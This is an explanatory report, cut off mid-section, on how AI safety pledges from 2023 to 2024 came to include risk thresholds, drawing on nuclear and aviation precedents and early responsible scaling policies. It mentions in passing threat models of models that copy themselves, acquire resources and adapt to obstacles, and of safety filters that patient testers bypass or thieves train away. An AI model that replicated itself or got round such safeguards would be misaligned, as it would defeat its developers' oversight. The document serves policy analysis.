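# How AI safety pledges came to include intolerable-risk thresholds, 2023 to 2024

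## What a risk threshold is and what it has to specify

A voluntary commitment on AI safety is a company's public promise about how it will build, test and release its systems. Governments often arrange these promises, but no law directly enforces them. Three texts of this kind appeared between July 2023 and May 2024, all aimed at developers of frontier AI. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

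Seven companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to test their most powerful new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The G7 governments' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which their leaders welcomed in October 2023, asked developers to find and reduce similar dangers throughout a model's life. Sixteen companies promised in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds.

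The government's part in such a promise is to bring the companies together and announce the result. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that officials had secured the July promises and were now convening a second group. A company that breaks its promise may lose customers or the goodwill of officials deciding whether to legislate, but it is not fined for the breach itself. Both sides treated the White House text as a stopgap, and the companies meant their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

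Companies first promised at the AI Seoul Summit to name a level of risk that is too high. How useful that promise is depends on the kind of threshold they set.

### Lines that do different jobs

A threshold specifies a line and what someone will do when it is crossed. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, opens by asking how many hot days make a heatwave. A meteorologist can answer with a number, but that number is only a definition until a hospital or a school has agreed to act when the weather reaches it. Similarly, the ability to help a novice make a pathogen becomes a threshold for AI models only when a company has said beforehand what it will do about a model that has it.

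People use "threshold" to mean several different things. A coverage threshold decides which models a pledge applies to. For example, where the White House text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". A capability threshold is a stated ability of the model that triggers a specified action. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, above which a specified action must follow.

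The clearest account of how these fit together is *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, just after the Seoul summit. It gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the help of the company's system. The last row of the table adapts that example, and the other wordings are also illustrations.

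| Kind of threshold | How it might read for help with a biological weapon | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | We will test for biological dangers every model more powerful than those already released. | A comparison with models on the market |
| Compute | We will tell the government about any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, and report our tests for biological dangers. | A count of operations, which the developer can forecast before training |
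| Capability | If a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, we will release it only with filters on such questions and tighter security. | Tests of the model, some of them with human participants |
| Risk | We will not release a model if that would raise the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon within a year by more than 0.01 percentage points. | An estimate that takes in the model, the safeguards and the people who might misuse it |

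A developer can keep the coverage and compute promises and still release a model that gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks, because neither promise sets a limit on how much danger is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look. They also point out that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the name "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds, so a policy that uses the term may not actually set a risk threshold.

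### Severe, residual and intolerable

Under the Seoul text, each company is to state the point at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, becomes intolerable. "Severe" describes how bad the harm would be, while "intolerable" is a judgment about whether anyone may run the risk of it. A dam above a town poses a severe risk, but most societies accept it because engineers can make a collapse very unlikely and people want the water.

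A definition of severe harm does not settle where the risk threshold lies. OpenAI, for instance, has defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An assessment of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave this only partial credit because OpenAI had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to the definition. The definition also includes no probability, so it covers a one-in-ten chance of several thousand deaths as well as a one-in-a-billion chance.

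Under the Seoul text, the words "unless adequately mitigated" allow a company to go ahead with a model that has a dangerous ability if it judges that the residual risk stays below its threshold. Residual risk is the level that remains after mitigation, which risk managers distinguish from inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, or guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. Much of the argument is then about how well these safeguards work rather than what the model can do. Safeguards can fail suddenly, for example if a thief copies the weights and gets the ability without the company's filters.

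Many developers instead measure marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. This is reasonable for dangers that exist without AI, and Koessler and colleagues prefer it for them, provided that the increase is measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. But the baseline could be a world without AI or a world that already contains every rival's model. If each developer counts only what its own model adds to what rivals already offer, the total risk can rise a long way through increases that are each too small to exceed any developer's threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds comparisons with existing AI in most company policies and warns that they can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. It also finds that companies often don't specify whether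 the attacker they have in mind is a novice or an expert, which can completely change the result of the assessment.

### How older industries draw the line

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published numerical risk limits. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons. In the middle region, a risk is tolerable, which HSE says does not mean acceptable. People put up with it for the sake of a benefit, on condition that somebody is controlling it properly. In the bottom region, a risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator usually asks for nothing more.

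An individual's risk of death falls in the top region above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It falls in the bottom region below 1 in a million a year for both groups. For a single major industrial site, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

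HSE based that last figure on a political decision about one place, the cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, rather than on a formula. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE then applied the figure to other places.

Inside the tolerable region, the operator must also keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk it removes is worth. There is no fixed formula for "grossly", but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, takes a factor of ten as its starting point for high risks, according to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). At that factor, an operator would have to pay up to £10 million for a measure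 that prevents £1 million of expected harm. ALARP probably affects operators more than the upper limits do, since HSE concedes that those limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers died at a rate of 1 in 21,438 a year, far below the 1-in-1,000 limit. A pledge that sets only an upper limit does not push a company whose risks lie just below it to reduce them further.

Aviation has a stricter but narrower threshold, which applies to individual failures. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited by Koessler and colleagues. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, so a target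 of fewer than one in 10 million would be an improvement. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 separate failures that could cause a fatal crash, and dividing the target equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion. The guidance is not binding, as its current edition, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), states. The binding regulation, the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), expresses the standard in words, defining an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type.

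In both industries a public authority sets the limit, and the firm has to show that it meets it. Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* sets out, and breaking the licence conditions is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or prison.

Participants in the OECD workshop doubted that AI could simply copy these numbers, because frontier models are new and keep changing, there is little data on past accidents, and people use them for almost everything. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. A harder problem for the analogy is that ONR, the nuclear regulator, does not apply its numerical framework to security. It cannot estimate the probability that an intelligent adversary will plan an attack in the way it estimates the probability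 of a pump failure, so it makes qualitative judgements instead. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is also an intelligent adversary, so the nuclear precedent supports numerical limits for accidents much better than for misuse.

### Why not measure the risk directly?

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the right idea but that nobody can rely on them yet. The case for them is that society cares about harm to people, and a capability is only a proxy for that harm. Limits stated in deaths or dollars can be equally strict for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds may correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, once it has a finished model ready to sell, that the risk was acceptable all along.

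However, the risk is hard to estimate. A developer can test what a model is able to do, but to estimate the probability of harm, it must also know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society would cope. A strict limit also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to defend when so much of it is guesswork. Someone must also decide what a life is worth and how cautious to be about the unknown, though companies already make those choices, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

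They propose using the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The company first states how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm, and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. After that, it mostly tests for the capability.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. The company assumes that ten groups attempt an attack each year, and its tests suggest that the new model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The added risk is about 10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at the level of ability found in those tests, and a model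 that reaches it must have safeguards that keep at least nine in ten groups from getting its help. If only one group a year attempted an attack, the added risk would be 1 in 1,000, and the same model would meet the limit without safeguards. Tests of the model cannot show how many groups will try, and governments know the most about that number because they have intelligence services.

The combination still requires guesswork, but moves it to an earlier date, when no particular launch depends on the answer, which has some value. Koessler and colleagues accept these limits and want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Most of the field had still not taken the first step two years later, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

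### Five questions to ask of a pledge

A company can promise a threshold and leave nearly all of this open. Five questions show how much it has settled.

1. What does the company measure? It may be compute, an ability or a probability of harm, and for the last two the answer also depends on the baseline and the attacker.
2. Who draws the line? Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice, since the people who would suffer the harm are mostly outside the company.
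3. Who judges whether a model has crossed it? A strict limit can become a lenient one if the developer alone runs the tests and interprets them.
4. What follows? The consequence could be a notice to the board, another round of tests, stronger safeguards or a halt.
5. Who can change the line, and when? HSE put its framework out as a draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses before it published the final version. At Seoul the companies reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, as long as they explained the changes in public.

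## The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code: testing without a limit

On 21 July 2023, executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined President Biden at the White House to announce eight promises on safety, security and trust. The first was to carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model behave dangerously. If the White House text contained a risk threshold, it would most naturally appear in that promise.

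For every major public release within the text's scope, the companies promised to give "significant attention" to five kinds of danger:

- help with developing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
- a model's ability to copy itself
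- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies made the same promise about each item, although a biased hiring tool and a guide to making nerve gas call for very different limits. They did not promise to keep any of these risks below a given level. The item on cyberattacks comes closest to advice on how to act on a finding, and it leans towards keeping the capability, because such skills also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

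### What follows from a bad result

The companies' sixth promise was to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial testing to judge its "fitness for deployment". That phrase implies that some models are unfit, but the companies did not agree on what would make a model unfit or promise to hold one back. They could also leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, since a detailed account of the information a model can provide about pathogens could help an attacker, but it makes the most alarming findings the hardest for outsiders to see.

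The preamble sounds stricter. In it, the White House gave companies a duty to establish that a product is safe before they release it. It then explained that this means testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing the risks and publishing the results. A company could do all of this, and so meet the duty, however badly its system did in the tests.

On the day the commitments were announced, Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reported that the firms had to report risks such as inappropriate use or bias, but not eliminate them, and that they needed no outside group's approval before a release. Soon afterwards, Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect decisions to deploy a model. They thought it natural to assume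 that the results would have some influence, but the commitments did not require companies to brief senior staff before deciding to launch, or to let outside experts test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one that might still change in training. A company could have promised either of these steps without quantifying risk.

A later attempt to grade the companies confirms that the commitments have little to do with levels of danger. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own wording for each. The indicators cover such things as whether a company does external red-teaming, limits access to its model weights and reports on its safety evaluations. None concerns how dangerous a model may be, so a company could score 30 out of 30 and still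 release a model that its own testers considered a serious biological threat.

No company scored 30. OpenAI scored highest of the 16 signatories, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the listed risks. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public by the end of 2024, and most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, so some may have tested more than they disclosed.

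### Which models the promises covered

The text's only threshold is a coverage threshold. Its scope clause limits the promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The company has to test a model that crosses this threshold, but crossing it does not count as a failure.

Whether the White House commitments cover a model depends on what is already on the market rather than on the harm the model could do. A company whose new model matched GPT-4 without surpassing it had not promised to red-team it, even if the company planned to let anyone download the weights. A specialised protein-design model would probably not be covered either, however capable it was in a laboratory, because it is not more powerful "overall". The text also contains no test for comparing two models' overall power.

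"Current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model released since then. If the frontier moves each time someone releases a better model, the promise mostly binds whichever company is ahead, and a rival that reaches the same dangerous ability three months later would have no duty to test for it.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has a different scope clause, which covers models more powerful than the best one the same company has produced. The original July clause would probably have covered almost nothing these companies made. If GPT-4 scored 100 on some scale of overall power, and a company whose best model scored 60 built one that scored 70, only the September clause would cover the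 new model.

The September companies gained some discretion in return. They promised to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". But a company often cannot know whether a model has a dangerous capability without testing for it.

### What the Hiroshima code added

The G7 governments published their code on 30 October 2023. It has a preamble and eleven actions for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and its list of dangers follows the White House list closely, in places word for word. The G7 added nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, disinformation, and the risk of a chain reaction with considerable harm to "up to an entire city". That last risk is the only item on either list that indicates how large a harm might be, but like the others it is listed as something to test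 for, with no probability attached.

The code is looser in form than the White House text. The G7 offered it as voluntary guidance, and most of it describes what organisations "should" do. The G7 published it without a list of companies that had agreed to it. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders only called on developers to commit to it.

Action 1 of the Hiroshima code goes further than the companies' White House commitments because it links testing to mitigation. Under the code, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. They should test at several checkpoints, especially before release, and use the results to decide how to reduce the risks, so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks".

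This standard implies that a risk can be too high, but it is weak. The testing and mitigation measures should, "for example, seek to ensure" that systems do not pose unreasonable risks, and the G7 did not define "unreasonable". Safety law often uses similar terms, such as "reasonably practicable" in Britain, but Britain's workplace regulator has published guidance on what that term means and can take a firm to court. The Hiroshima code gives developers no numerical limit, and no inspector checks whether they comply.

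The G7's follow-up to the code left companies to define unreasonable risk for themselves. The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to help monitor the code, and the OECD wrote a questionnaire for companies. The first question in this questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is how a company defines or classifies different types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Two companies could therefore follow the same code with quite different ideas of what is unreasonable.

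Under action 5, developers should write and disclose policies for governing and managing risk, keep them up to date and train their staff in them. This is the closest either 2023 text comes to the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. But action 5 is much more about having a policy than about what the policy contains. The specific policies it lists for disclosure are privacy policies, covering personal data, users' prompts and the systems' outputs. A company could satisfy action 5 with a policy that names a responsible executive and requires a yearly review but sets no point at which work must stop.

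Action 3 repeats the White House's idea of a fitness test but applies it at an earlier stage. Developers should publish the results of red-teaming done to evaluate a model's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage". Like the White House commitments, Action 3 sets no standard that a model must meet to pass.

### Is "not acceptable" a red line?

One sentence in the code's preamble is stronger than all of this. In it, the G7 say that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, are particularly harmful to people or communities, help terrorists, encourage criminal use or create "substantial risks" to people's safety, security or human rights. They call such conduct "not acceptable".

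A red line prohibits something regardless of its benefits. The sentence in the Hiroshima code is a red line in this sense because it makes no exception for useful systems. It also applies to development as well as deployment, whereas the White House red-teaming promise concerns public releases. The G7 governments had therefore accepted in writing that some AI systems are too dangerous to build seven months before the Seoul summit.

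The wording is hard to apply because the G7 attached no probability to "substantial" and did not say whether it meant the risk before a company adds safeguards or the risk that remains afterwards. The phrase "in ways that" suggests the second reading, since a company that adds filters changes how it deploys the model.

The clause on terrorism shows why a prohibition of this kind needs a threshold. A model that translates documents and drafts emails makes a terrorist's work slightly easier, so a strict reading of the clause would ban every general-purpose model. The loosest reading would cover only developers who intend to help terrorists, and they are unlikely to follow a G7 code of conduct. Any sensible reading lies between these two and requires someone to decide how much help is too much.

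The code does not appoint anyone to decide whether a system has become unacceptable. The G7 encouraged organisations to set up "self-assessment mechanisms", so by default each developer judges its own systems. The code's eleven actions include testing, reporting and security, but none calls for a developer to make that judgment and halt work if the system is unacceptable.

The sentence may still have some effect. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a voluntary code can serve as a reference in private contracts and influence civil liability decisions. If a released model helped cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers could cite the sentence against the developer. A judge would then have to decide what "substantial" means after the harm had already occurred.

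### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model more powerful than any on the market. Biologists on its red team find that the model can guide a graduate student through making a known pathogen and correct the practical mistakes that usually cause beginners to fail. The company adds filters that block most of the team's attempts to get this help, but a patient tester can still get around them.

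| Question for the company | White House text, July 2023 | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Must it reduce the danger? | It has promised research on making models robust against misuse, but no fix for this model. | It should mitigate the risk, with the aim that the model does not pose "unreasonable" risks. |
| Must it tell a government? | It has promised to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities, with no deadline. | It should share information with public authorities "as appropriate". |
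| Must it tell the public? | Yes, in a report on the released model, but it may withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish. | It should publish details of its evaluations and the red-teaming results. |
| Must it guard the weights? | Yes, while they are unreleased, whatever the tests find. | It should, with security suited to the risks. |
| May it release the model? | Yes. | It should not if the risk is "substantial", which it judges for itself. |

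Under the White House text, the company could release the model the next morning without breaking any promise, provided that it publishes its report. The text sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require it to come out before the model. If the company kept the model for its own staff, it wouldn't have to publish a report, because that duty applies only to public releases. And if the model only matched the best one on the market, the promise to run the tests wouldn't cover it.

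The Hiroshima code is more demanding. A company that ignored the finding and released the model without filters would plainly go against action 1. The case described here is harder to judge, because the company has added filters but some danger remains. Its managers could argue that few people have the patience to beat the filters and that the remaining risk is reasonable. A biosecurity expert could reply that one success might kill thousands. Both would be using the code's own terms, and nothing in the code would settle their disagreement.

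Many companies would delay such a model anyway, to protect their reputations and because their staff would not want to help someone commit mass murder. But neither text contained a rule that an employee who wanted a delay could show to a chief executive who wanted to launch.

### Why neither text set a limit

Neither the White House nor the G7 explained why it set no limit, so the reasons have to be inferred from what they wrote about other matters.

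One possible explanation for the lack of a limit is the state of the science. The White House text describes evaluations, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and it would have been odd for companies to promise a numerical limit on a risk that nobody could estimate. But this explains the lack of a number much better than the lack of a rule, since Anthropic, one of the seven companies, published a policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities only two months later, in September 2023. The text is also precise about watermarking, even though that technology was immature too. It specifies that a watermark should identify the service or model that created the content, that it need not identify the user, and that the default voices of AI assistants don't need one.

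Both texts were also stopgaps. The companies' promises were to lapse once regulation arrived, and the G7 asked developers to follow the code while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the code as a complement to the binding rules of the EU's AI Act, which legislators were then finalising. Officials who expect a law soon have less reason to fight over a limit in a pledge, but a stopgap matters most when the law is slow. The US government later rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI, which was part of what the companies' commitments were meant to lead to, but, as Wang and colleagues note, it never undid the commitments themselves.

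The best-documented reason the Hiroshima code set no risk threshold is that its drafters needed to agree. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) says they used "a certain level of abstraction" so that parties with different perspectives could accept the text. Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, said there that building consensus came first, though being as specific as possible was also very important. He considered it a great achievement to have included any specifics at all, and stressed the speed of the work. The G7 completed the whole framework about seven months after launching the process, and a threshold for unacceptable risk would have been among the hardest things to agree on in that time.

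The evidence on Washington is less direct. The seven companies differed over releases. Meta had let people download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant, and Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the announcement avoided the question. A limit on dangerous capabilities would have forced the companies to address it, because a company that has published its weights cannot later add a filter to every copy. But Microsoft was open to stricter rules. Its president, Brad Smith, said at the time that the company supported a licensing regime for the most powerful models.

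### The critics and the governments' answer

Much of the criticism in 2023 was about accountability rather than the lack of a limit. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said many technology companies had not acted on past voluntary pledges.

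In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) welcomed the promises but found them "vague or incomplete" on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They wanted independent audits, target dates and consequences for companies that fell short, with civil society groups helping to define those consequences. They also warned that American legislation might take a long time. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) defended the commitments but conceded that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late".

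Others objected to who had been involved. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa said that companies with a financial stake should join the conversation but not lead it. This matters for thresholds because a company that sets the limit on its own product has an obvious interest in a lenient one.

Researchers who tried to apply the commitments also found them vague. Two members of Wang's team independently scored the 16 companies on 30 indicators and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. Ambiguous wording was a main cause, since it is hard to judge, for example, whether a company has done enough to "advance privacy". If two researchers with a shared rubric can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the public has little chance of noticing when a company breaks one.

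The Hiroshima code drew similar complaints. In the subtitle of its commentary on the code, *The G7 AI Guidelines*, the consultancy Forrester called the guidelines long on good intentions and short on detail and substance. CSIS saw more promise in the code as a common reference for national laws, but judged that it was still not specific enough to be useful guidance. It recommended a clearer definition of advanced AI, a way to sort systems by their potential for harm, and regular audits. Sorting systems this way would have been a step towards thresholds, but would not itself have set a limit.

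American officials largely accepted the point about enforcement. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but said new laws and oversight would also be necessary. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce them. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he said that holding the private sector accountable would also take legislation. He told Bloomberg that the government had to work out "the next round of commitments" as the technology changed. When the second group of companies joined in September, the White House described the promises as a bridge to government action and said an executive order was coming.

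Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took much the same view in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The officials' answer was reasonable on enforcement, because only a legislature could fully provide it, but it did not address the missing limit, which companies could have set without waiting for a law.

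In the code, the G7 had promised to develop monitoring tools and to revise the text as the technology changed. Monitoring did not begin until February 2025, when the OECD opened a voluntary questionnaire to any organisation. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. A second version followed in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school (OECD, 2026).

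The Seoul commitments influenced the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, in which organisations have to explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may count as "unreasonable". The wording nearly matches the Seoul text, but uses the G7's term "unreasonable" instead of "intolerable", and a footnote cites Seoul as a source of capability thresholds. Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their decision-making process instead.

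## Where threshold language came from and why governments took it up

Sixty days after the White House ceremony, Anthropic, one of the seven companies, made the kind of promise that the eight commitments lacked. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, described dangerous abilities that a future model might have and listed the protections they would require (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause training if a model developed such abilities before the protections were in place. It credited the design to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the separate organisation METR.

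### The ARC Evals scheme

ARC Evals described the scheme in general terms a week later, in what is now METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. "Scaling" covers any way of making systems more capable, including better tools and prompts as well as more computation. ARC Evals thought a good policy should have five components:

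- limits: the observations about dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, or possibly unsafe
- protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly
- response: the developer's readiness to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up quickly
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps to the policy, to criticise it, and to see changes coming

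At the White House, companies had promised evaluation and some protections, but no limits and no response.

ARC Evals considered a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The developer would have to be confident that no user, including its own staff, could get this help, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not stop users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop building models with that ability until its security improved, even if it had excellent filters.

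The White House list already included testing for self-replication. ARC Evals added that if a model could copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to obstacles before its developer had good enough security, the developer might have to confine it to extremely secure settings or stop further development. For a model that might be able to cause human extinction, a policy could commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

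ARC Evals wanted the scheme to appeal to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who expects no dangerous abilities for decades gives up little by promising to stop when they appear, while someone who expects them next year can expect the stop to come then. Both have to trust the tests for those abilities, though, and ARC Evals admitted that the science was very new and might not produce tests that catch real dangers without constant false alarms.

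ARC Evals also suggested an exception to the pause, because cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, and the requirement was presumably meant in part to discourage them from using the exception. Even so, the exception makes the pause depend on what rivals do as well as on test results.

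### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. The definition specifies a size of harm but no probability, so it is not a risk threshold. In practice, Anthropic used capability thresholds, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

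A chess program is at ASL-1 and poses no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic put its own model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. In an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

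Two details made the ASL-3 threshold stricter than it looks. Anthropic counted any ability that someone could bring out with further training for less than 1% of the original training cost. A dangerous model that had learned to refuse harmful requests would still meet the threshold, since a thief could probably train the refusals away for less than that. Anthropic also left other companies' language models out of the baseline, so a dangerous model would still count even if a rival had already released a similar one. However, Anthropic did not put a number on "substantially".

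Since a model can gain abilities in the middle of training, Anthropic also needed a way to avoid overshooting. It would test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model of that ability would have needed without improvements in technique. It aimed to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. If the danger begins at 60 units, the tests should trigger at about 10. In the worst case, a model passes a test at just under 10 units and Anthropic does not test it again until just under 40, when it fails with about 20 units to spare.

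If a model failed a test during training, Anthropic would switch on the next level's security measures and continue, provided they were ready. Otherwise, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If not, it could resume only after defining the next level and putting that level's security measures in place. If the model had already crossed the next level's threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would decide whether to delete them.

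Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only after world-class experts it brought in had spent at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously useful help in causing a catastrophe, and had failed. In the policy, Anthropic itself contrasted this required result with its July promise, which was only to carry out red-teaming.

Anthropic still set the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic also said it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. It did promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge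 in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### The British menu

The British government was meanwhile preparing the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In September, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies for their safety policies. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the question on scaling, in which the government asked under what conditions a company would "consider it unsafe to continue AI deployment" or, as appropriate, development. The White House and G7 texts had not required companies to answer that question.

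On 27 October 2023, the UK Government published its own ideas in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The document listed nine areas of practice. Six came from the White House commitments, but the first, "responsible capability scaling", did not. The practices under that heading form a sequence, which is easiest to follow using the earlier example of a model that can guide a graduate student through making a pathogen and whose filters a patient tester can bypass.

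The company would begin by assessing the plausible risks, including unlikely but severe ones. It would do this before training because someone could steal or leak even a model that the company never released.

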